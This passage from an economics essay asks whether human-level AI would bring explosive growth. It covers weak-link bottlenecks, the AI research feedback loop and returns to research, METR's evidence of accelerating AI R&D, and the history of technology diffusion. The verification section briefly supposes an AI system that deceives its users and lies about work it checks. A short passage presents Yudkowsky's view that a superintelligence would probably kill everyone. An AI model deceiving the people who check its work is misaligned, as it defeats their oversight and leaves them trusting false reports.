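The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) makes a different criticism of the scenarios. Like most economic studies of AI, they focus on how much more the economy could produce and largely leave out what people would want the extra output for. This criticism is fair, and it leads back to the Baumol effect. If people most want more time with a good teacher or carer, cheaper reports and software will add less to growth than their production costs suggest.

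### Acemoglu's small estimate

Daron Acemoglu reached his well-known low estimate in a similar way, by multiplying the share of the economy that AI would affect by the cost it would save there. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that the result was an increase in TFP of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Acemoglu lowered this to under 0.53 percent because many tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success, which makes them hard for AI to learn.

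Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. Such a difference doesn't require extreme assumptions. TFP would rise by 0.66 percent if AI did tasks worth 4.4 percent of GDP and cut their cost by 15 percent, and by 7 percent if it did tasks worth 20 percent of GDP and cut their cost by 35 percent.

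Both estimates are about AI of limited ability over a single decade, so neither is evidence that human-level AI would have small effects. The work that people do now accounts for about 60 percent of GDP. If AI did all of it at half the cost, the formula in the Anthropic Institute's model would give a rise in TFP of about 50 percent. Korinek and colleagues warn that the formula becomes less accurate for large changes, and it leaves out the extra capital that firms would build. Even so, the calculation shows that Acemoglu's low estimate comes from his assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

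### Which weak links would human-level AI leave?

Once AI reaches human level, human ability is by definition no longer a weak link. Anyone who expects such AI but still thinks weak links will slow growth needs to say which tasks would remain unautomated and why they would limit output.

The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from other work. By his definition, reproduced in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Maintaining the power supply is very likely a bottleneck, but professional sport may not be. The economy could keep growing with the same number of matches each year, as long as there was a limit to what people would pay for one more.

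In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, so any jobs that people keep don't limit growth. Jones and Tonetti instead treat every task as essential. Their examples of work that people will probably keep for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Of these, rewiring buildings seems the most likely to slow the construction of factories and data centres.

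**Physical work** is the most plausible weak link under definitions of AGI that cover only non-physical tasks. Robots have advanced more slowly than software, and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues that people could keep essential physical jobs for this reason. If computing power is limited, people keep these jobs as long as automating them remains very expensive. If it can grow without limit, people keep them only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, which is much harder to believe.

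*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that once AI can do cognitive work, the rewards for automating manual labour would be enormous, and that AI could help design the robots and direct people in building them. Physical work could therefore delay a takeoff for as long as it takes to develop and manufacture good robots. That delay can't explain slow growth in the economists' rapid scenario, because robots in that scenario can already fix the plumbing in any home.

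**Verification** could still limit growth after robots arrive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the true bottleneck is the cost of having people check what AI does. The limit depends on how long checking takes. If it takes a tenth of the time the work used to take, output can still rise tenfold before people run out of hours. AI that equals people at every task also equals them at checking, so human checks would be necessary only where people didn't trust AI to check AI. They might have good reason not to, because a system that deceives its users would probably also lie about the work it checks.

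A preference for **human contact** limits growth because people want some services from a person, however good the machine is. This limit grows as everything else becomes cheap and people spend more of their income on those services. But this shift, part of the Baumol effect, takes hold only after output has already risen a great deal. Demand for human carers and musicians could therefore explain slow growth in 2080 better than slow growth in the decade after human-level AI.

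**Legal responsibility** can create a weak link regardless of what AI can do, because a law can require a human judge or doctor. How much this limits output depends on what the law requires the human to do. A doctor who only has to sign an AI's diagnosis could handle hundreds of patients a day, while one who has to examine each patient could see few more than now. Legislators can change such laws, and voters would press them to as the services the laws kept scarce became more expensive.

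These four limits could easily keep growth below 30 percent a year, but keeping it at 3.5 percent is much harder. The extra percentage point of growth that the economists expected in the rapid scenario would make output about 22 percent larger after 20 years. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and workers can change jobs, machines would only have to take over 18 percent of the work to produce that gain. For growth to be no faster than that, people would have to keep doing the other 82 percent, even though AI could do most of it.

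The economists' forecast makes more sense if displaced workers find little else to do. Jones's 19 percent gain from automating all cognitive labour, spread over 20 years, comes to about 0.9 percentage points a year, almost exactly what the median economist expected. Leaving out robots and assuming that displaced workers do nothing useful afterwards makes this a very pessimistic reading of the rapid scenario. Slow adoption is a simpler explanation, because tasks that firms could automate but don't will limit output as much as tasks that machines can't do.

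### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Bazzichi and colleagues point out that economists who model automated research disagree about whether bottlenecks rule out explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, bottlenecks slow the explosion by decades. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough.

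In their model, progress in one research sector speeds up research in others. Better software speeds up hardware research, for example, and vice versa. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

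The six-year result comes from a simulation that its authors call simple, and it depends heavily on automation advancing fast enough. That condition is reasonable in principle, since under Jones and Tonetti's rule growth can be as fast as one likes if the human share of tasks shrinks quickly enough. Whether it will shrink that quickly depends on things that neither model can establish, such as how soon robots can do general physical work and how soon employers will use them.

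Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, traces their disagreement to when robots will become capable. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation, and thinks Jones's model would also give the higher figure if it assumed earlier automation. The blogger reads Jones's slower simulation as implying that machines won't match people at general physical labour until the 2040s or later, but expects them to do so around 2030. Once they do, the blogger thinks, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would hardly matter, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy. Jones's estimates of past automation can't settle the question, since their data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much of the work it does now.

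## Could AI research speed up sharply while the economy does not?

Companies can automate AI research without robots, patients or building sites, since most of the work is writing code, running it and measuring the result. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate it before most other work, because AI research has many clear measures of success, automating it would bring a large competitive advantage, and AI companies know their own work better than they know other people's work. If this is right, AI could improve very quickly for a time while GDP barely changed.

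### The software feedback loop

AI progress comes partly from more and better chips and partly from better software, meaning the algorithms, code and data that go into a model. A company that finds a better algorithm can use it in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture and install. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a feedback loop that could run on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems that do research improve the software, which lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further.

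The automated workforce could be far larger than the human one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one test, models produced about half a million tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while OpenAI employs a few thousand at most. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

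Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on *r*, the returns to research effort: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is the ratio λ/β from the growth models, which is about one-third for the US economy as a whole. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If *r* is above one, the larger workforce more than makes up for ideas having become harder to find, and the next doubling comes sooner. In the simplest case, where twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, each doubling takes

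2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table starts from an estimate that Chan and colleagues use, in which better software currently doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Pace after ten doublings, relative to the start | Time that ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 years |
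| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 10 | 1.6 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 27 | 1.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. If *r* = 1.5, the doublings take less than two years, and progress ends up ten times as fast as it began. If *r* = 0.7, they take two decades, and progress slows to a twentieth of its original pace.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues rely on these estimates. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess.

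Using averages of Ho and Whitfill's results, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Those averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. But if doubling the number of researchers only doubled the rate of discovery, and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would still come in about two years.

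The estimate of *r* is the weaker part of the calculation. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in an area, so their results depend on where they drew its boundaries. Computing power also grew very fast over the same years, so some of the progress they credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make their *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, which would make *r* too low. Even if *r* is above one now, it can't stay there forever, because software can't become infinitely efficient.

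### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues discuss four obstacles. The first is diminishing returns, which *r* measures directly. The others are limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Millions of extra AI researchers would compete for the same machines.

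How much this would slow them depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a very large model. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. But if experiments have to grow as the largest models do, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest models by the same factor. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this question mixed. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

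A related problem is that some improvements pay off only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that pretraining algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability would equal

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. Once *A* has overtaken *T*, a brilliant new algorithm adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

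Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have largely got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. AI research suits this method well, because an AI agent can change code and quickly test whether the result is better.

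The tasks that AI can't yet do are the weak links of AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for them by replacing *r* with two returns, one for capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) and one for efficiency (the amount of work a chip yields on those tasks). Progress eventually stalls if only efficiency improves, because the weak links remain, and it also stalls if only capability improves, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires both returns to be above one.

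The paper's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete half the time. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needed people. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across the published estimates, an explosion followed 49 percent of the time. The ranges only reflect how much the estimates disagree, so 49 percent isn't the probability that an explosion will happen. The simulations also leave out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

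The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements matter. None of those in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. In most of the simulations, capability was already improving fast enough for an explosion, so longer time horizons are weaker evidence of one than they seem.

Finally, the largest training runs can take three months or more, which would limit how often a company could produce a new generation of models. Companies can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Nobody has measured how much either approach could reduce the delay.

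### Is the loop strong enough yet?

AI already does much of the work inside the leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

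Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. The index combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Anthropic's best model of February 2025. Even if Anthropic's engineers were right that Claude had made them four times as productive, the gain was only about 9 percent a point, compounded over the 16 points. AI's contribution to research was therefore too small to sustain the acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is growing.

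Newer evidence suggests that AI research is speeding up. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

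Doubling the pace of AI progress probably took far more than a doubling of research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that labour increased about tenfold. She reasons that part of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, so software must have been improving two or three times as fast as before to double progress overall. If experiments matter as much as labour in finding better software, labour had to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Her estimate is higher because ideas also get harder to find when people use them up faster. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

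If that self-report is accurate, the loop may already have passed the threshold set by Cunningham and colleagues. A rise from four times to twelve times would be enough if Anthropic's models gained fewer than about eight points on the index over the same period. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and total research effort rises by less than researchers' speed because experiments don't get faster too.

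If Cotra's estimate is right, ten times as much research labour only doubled the pace of AI progress, in a field where experiments are unusually quick. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he used to, but he has become only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A doubling without any sign of a computing bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that limited computing power will stop the loop, but a later bottleneck, which he always considered more plausible, remains possible.

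METR's update on time horizons, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so the best public models would go from tasks of 27 hours to tasks of almost seven working weeks. These tasks have checkable answers, though. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Research needs both kinds of ability, and so far AI has mainly improved at the kind that is easier to test.

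A second METR finding from November 2026 concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had published OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models going back to 2022. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

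The feedback loop could explain this, but there is a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. Consistent with this, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

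GPT-5.2 was nonetheless far more capable than GPT-4, so pretraining loss misses a great deal of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Broader measures of capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The assessment of Anthropic is better evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, even though most of the assessment's data is missing.

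### Why the economy might not follow

A software loop, in which AI helps improve AI software, runs on the chips a company already has, so it could in principle accelerate without any growth in the rest of the economy. GDP would rise only once AI became better at work that customers pay for, and companies may delay that by keeping their best models for internal use.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. An AI system could become much better at speeding up training code and still be poor at managing a warehouse. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles and advances in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays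 slow.

A narrow acceleration could also end early. If a program already uses half of a chip's full speed, better code can at most double the program's speed. And if training a model has two expensive steps and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, so improving the first further saves little. But a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn unfamiliar jobs from a few examples, and then broad capabilities would improve quickly too.

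Outside computing, the main limit is physical time. Even a very capable researcher cannot shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years. Engineers have to test whether new materials withstand heat, strain and wear, and builders have to wait for concrete to set. Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines, which AI could help design faster but people would still have to manufacture, distribute and give to patients one at a time. These delays also mean that AI gets feedback more slowly than it does when learning to program. In biology, an experiment may take months of laboratory work and still give an unclear answer.

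Delays of this kind mostly postpone growth. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, and AI makes the design instant but the testing no faster. If AI also designs ten times as many good drugs, patients see no difference for eight years and then get ten times as many new drugs every year. A shortage of laboratories, factories or trial volunteers could hold growth back for longer by limiting how many products people can test at once. AI could ease the shortage by choosing better drugs to test, since most drugs that enter human trials fail.

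A slow economy could in turn hold back AI. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and investors can't keep paying for that indefinitely if GDP grows by 3 percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe this risk as running out of GDP. Local opposition is another limit, and it stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The more AI progress depends on extra chips, the harder it is for AI to keep advancing rapidly for decades while the economy grows slowly. That is plausible only if better software can sustain the progress by itself.

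### A leap before the economy changes

Yudkowsky expects a leap in capability before the economy changes much, partly because he thinks a small change in a mind can have enormous effects. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees have no science or industry. An AI that crossed a similar threshold might go from modestly useful to overwhelmingly powerful without spending years in between. He also thinks regulation keeps weaker AI from having much effect on large sectors such as housing and medicine, so people would get little warning from GDP.

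Christiano responds to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every generation of models as useful as they can, so large gains should show up along the way. METR's time horizons support him on this point, since they have lengthened rapidly but fairly steadily. But steady progress in capability doesn't guarantee steady effects on economic output. If regulation and physical delays keep AI out of most sectors, Yudkowsky could still be right about GDP.

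His view offers little support for expecting slow growth to continue after human-level AI. He thinks that a superintelligence would learn more from each experiment than human scientists do, so it would need far fewer of them and would soon develop physical technology of its own, and that this would probably kill everyone. If he is right, ordinary growth beforehand would not be evidence against such a leap.

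### Research or ordinary work?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of the founders of the automation company Mechanize, argue that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy rather than from research. Few people work in research, and much past growth came from investment in capital. A researcher's job also involves planning, handling equipment and working with colleagues, so an AI that could do all of it could probably do most other jobs too. They think the economy may well grow explosively, but they expect this to happen through automation across the economy rather than through a few laboratories racing ahead of everyone else.

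The growth equations partly support them. If returns to research are one-third, a tenfold increase in research effort across the economy would eventually make technology about 2.2 times as productive as it would otherwise have been. In the simplest weak-link model, machines could achieve nearly the same gain by taking over half of all existing work.

Events at the AI companies are harder to reconcile with Erdil and Barnett's view. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI has taken over a large share of the company's research, while most other occupations have changed far less. But the parts of research that still need people, such as deciding which questions are worth asking, may require the general ability they have in mind. If so, the feedback loop between AI and AI research would stay weak until AI could also do most other work, and research and the rest of the economy would accelerate at about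 the same time.

### Decades of technology in a few years

The opposing view is that superhuman AI would speed up all of science, not only AI research. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and new forms of manufacturing by years or decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further and suggests that a century of progress could happen in less than a decade.

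Such claims don't require ideas to become easier to find. Suppose that returns to research stay at one-third, that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery, and that US TFP now grows by 1 percent a year. The table shows what would then happen if research effort across the economy suddenly jumped and stayed at its new level.

| Research effort, relative to today | Average TFP growth over the first ten years | Years of progress at today's pace that this represents | TFP growth after 17 years |
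|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.2% | 22 | 1.2% |
| 10 times | 4.7% | 46 | 1.6% |
| 100 times | 12% | 115 | 1.9% |

A hundredfold increase in research would therefore produce more than a century of progress in ten years. TFP would rise by 59 percent in the first year, because in the equation everyone can use an idea as soon as a researcher has it. In reality, people would first have to test the ideas and then build the factories to use them.

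AI would also multiply only some of the inputs to research. If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes for AI research, 100 times as much labour gives ten times the research effort, and researchers make 46 years of progress in the decade. If experiments are harder to replace than that, as they may be in medicine, the gain is smaller still. A good simulation of the human body could make many trials unnecessary, but researchers would need years of experiments to learn whether they could trust it.

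In all three cases, growth falls back below 2 percent within 17 years (last column), because the burst uses up the easier ideas. If the jump came at the end of 2030, growth would be below 2 percent by late 2047, which is in the middle of the period for which economists forecast TFP growth of 2.5 percent in the rapid scenario. Most of the extra progress would already have happened, in years the survey did not cover. For growth to stay high into the late 2040s, research effort would have to keep increasing, which would probably require ever more chips, laboratories and robots.

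## How long does it take to put capable AI to use?

An AI company can use a better training method on the day its engineers find one. But before a hospital or a bank can use a better AI system, its managers must decide which work to hand over, reorganise the rest, train staff, replace old equipment, and settle who is liable if the system makes a mistake. The spread of a working technology into use, which economists call diffusion, took decades for the most important technologies of the past.

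### Electric motors and computers

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly twenty more years to reach half. Manufacturing productivity growth sped up only in the 1920s, when it was about five percentage points a year higher than in the previous decade. David attributed about half of the increase to electric motors.

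Factory owners had good reasons to be slow to electrify. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in whatever order suited the work. But that usually required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money could sensibly wait until it wore out.

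Computers followed a similar path. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, then by nearly 3 percent for about a decade, before slowing again. So computers took a long time to raise productivity growth, and the increase of about one and a half percentage points was temporary.

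The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long countries took to adopt new technologies in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones, and differences in adoption explained at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

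Comin and Hobijn's figure of 45 years is mostly the delay before a technology first arrives in a country. Chatbots reached most of the world within months. The remaining delay is between a technology's first use and its use in most of the work it could do, and this is the delay that held back American factories.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, partly because it also helps people invent things. But they point out that its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level.

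The table shows how much the speed of adoption affects economic growth. It gives the extra growth per year when use of AI is rising fastest, assuming that use follows the usual S-shaped curve (slow at first, then fast, then slow again) and that each extra percentage point of use raises output by the same proportion.

| Time for use to rise from 10 to 90 percent | If full use doubles output | If full use multiplies output by ten |
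|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| 20 years | 3.9% | 13% |
| 10 years | 7.9% | 29% |

Slow diffusion is enough to keep growth within its historical range if full use of AI would only double output, but if it would multiply output by ten, growth would rise well above that range even if AI spread as slowly as electricity did. So a forecaster who expects both human-level AI and 3.5 percent growth can't justify that forecast by slow diffusion alone, unless she expects diffusion to take much longer than 40 years or the eventual gain to be fairly small.

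### Moll and Imas's case for 4 to 5 percent

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening and will continue. Yet they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

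Their horizon runs to about 2041, so it covers most of the years left out of the survey by Karger and colleagues. Their baseline is also higher than the 3.5 percent that the median economist in that survey expected for the late 2040s under the rapid scenario.

Moll and Imas begin by asking readers to think about levels of income, such as how much richer people will be in 15 years. Someone who answers "twice as rich" has forecast growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas expect most people to give much lower forecasts when they think this way.

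This exercise helps people notice what their forecasts imply, but it doesn't show which forecasts are right. A level of income can sound absurd and still be reached. Few people in China in 1980 would have guessed that its economy would roughly quadruple in 15 years, as it did. China isn't a close parallel, though, because it was catching up with richer countries.

Moll and Imas also note that growth won't jump overnight, so it would have to be faster later for output to reach the same level. If growth rose steadily from 2 percent now and output doubled in 15 years, growth would be about 7.5 percent by the end. A forecast of 4 to 5 percent average growth is therefore compatible with an economy that is clearly taking off by 2041.

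Moll and Imas may also overstate one of the predictions they criticise. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100 percent a year. But output would double twice in a decade if it grew by 15 percent a year.

Second, they concede that nothing in growth theory rules out explosive growth. Third, they list five assumptions behind models of such growth and argue that all five must hold for growth to reach double digits.

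**Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy.** In the simplest weak-link model, free machines take over some of the work and people move to the rest. If growth from other causes is 2 percent a year, machines must take over about 30 percent of today's work for the economy to grow 4.5 percent a year for 15 years, and about two-thirds for it to grow 10 percent a year over the same period.

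Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* seems to contradict this. In the research group's simulation of AI and the economy, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. Speed explains most of the difference. In the simple model, automating 30 percent of work raises output by 43 percent, which is 20 percent a year if it happens in two years and 2.4 percent a year if it takes 15. So automation that is far from complete can make growth explosive for a while, but only if it happens quickly. Moll and Imas therefore have good reason to treat speed as the central issue.

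**People must keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** Moll and Imas name three things that could prevent this: messy jobs, "relational" goods and scarce physical inputs. The point about messy jobs comes from the economist Luis Garicano, whose argument Coy summarises in *May Your Job Be Messy*. In his account, AI takes over a job completely only once it passes an "autonomy threshold", which is higher for messier work. AI is already passing the threshold for clean, checkable tasks such as drafting a routine contract clause. It is mostly still below the threshold for the work of a nurse or a store manager, which mixes thinking with physical and social tasks.

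Relational goods are goods that people value partly because a human provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards them as machines make everything else cheap, much as workers once moved from farms to factories and offices. *The task is not the job* describes an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel on how much more people will pay for something others can't have. This premium fell by half when a machine had made the item.

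Messy jobs are a more convincing obstacle over 15 years than relational goods, because they already make up a large part of the economy. Spending moves to relational goods mainly after people have become richer, and shifts like this can be slow. Agriculture took most of a century to shrink from 40 percent of American workers to under 2 percent. But messy jobs would stop being an obstacle once AI reached human level. The remaining obstacles would be relational goods and physical inputs such as energy.

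**Firms must invest to produce the output, and someone must buy it.** Very fast growth would need large investment, as the growth models imply. Weak demand seems less likely to be a lasting obstacle. If the profits from AI went to people who saved most of them, lower interest rates or government spending could support demand, as would building data centres and robots. Weak demand could still delay a boom, because firms are reluctant to build factories before they see customers.

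**AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much economic value.** To cut annual growth from 10 percent to 5 percent for 15 years, attacks would have to leave the economy half as large as it would otherwise have been. A single disaster that permanently destroyed a tenth of output would lower average growth over the period by only about 0.7 points a year. Attacks would more plausibly slow growth by making firms afraid to connect AI to their systems, which would be another reason for slow automation.

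**AI must automate research and make technology grow explosively.** This would certainly help, but the Anthropic Institute's model reaches double-digit growth in its extreme scenario with almost no help from faster research. Moll and Imas cite the same model in their favour because only that scenario reaches double digits. But the scenario also shows that they are wrong, at least about a short boom, to say that all five assumptions must hold.

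The assumptions are also correlated, since AI that automated research could help to secure software and take on messy jobs too. Several of them are therefore more likely to hold at once than if they were independent.

Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders might expect too much because they generalise from their own surroundings, have an interest in believing in a boom, or find the mathematics of growth theory appealing. The first explanation is plausible, since programmers have seen their own work change faster than almost anyone else's. But economists can expect too little if they generalise from technologies that couldn't do a whole job.

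Moll has bet on his view. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho will pay $240,000 if US output per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise they win $60,000 from Will MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. At these odds, Moll and Ho should expect to profit if they put the chance of such growth below 20 percent, and their opponents if they put it higher. The bet is therefore some evidence of how unlikely Moll thinks an explosion is by 2033, but not of how confident he is in his 4 to 5 percent baseline, since he would also win if the economy grew by 14 percent every year.

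Others expect double-digit growth even sooner. International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026) reports Jack Clark's October statement that AI could raise US output from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. If none of that increase were inflation, output would grow about 10 percent a year for four years.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative. They expect AI's economic and social effects to unfold over decades and people to stay in control of it.

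They divide progress into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then decide to adopt the products, and diffusion follows as organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid invention doesn't guarantee rapid effects.

In a slide presentation of the same name, Narayanan notes that an AI model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. He adds that a model may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough for anyone to depend on it. He also argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads to find the rare situations in which the cars failed.

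According to the slides, generative AI was used in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American work hours, although 40 percent of adults used it, and it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI makes people about 25 percent more productive in the hours when they use it. At that rate, even using AI in every working hour would bring only a one-time gain of 25 percent. The effects so far have therefore been small because of the limits of the AI of the time, as well as how little people used it. Better AI would increase both the hours of use and the gain in each hour.

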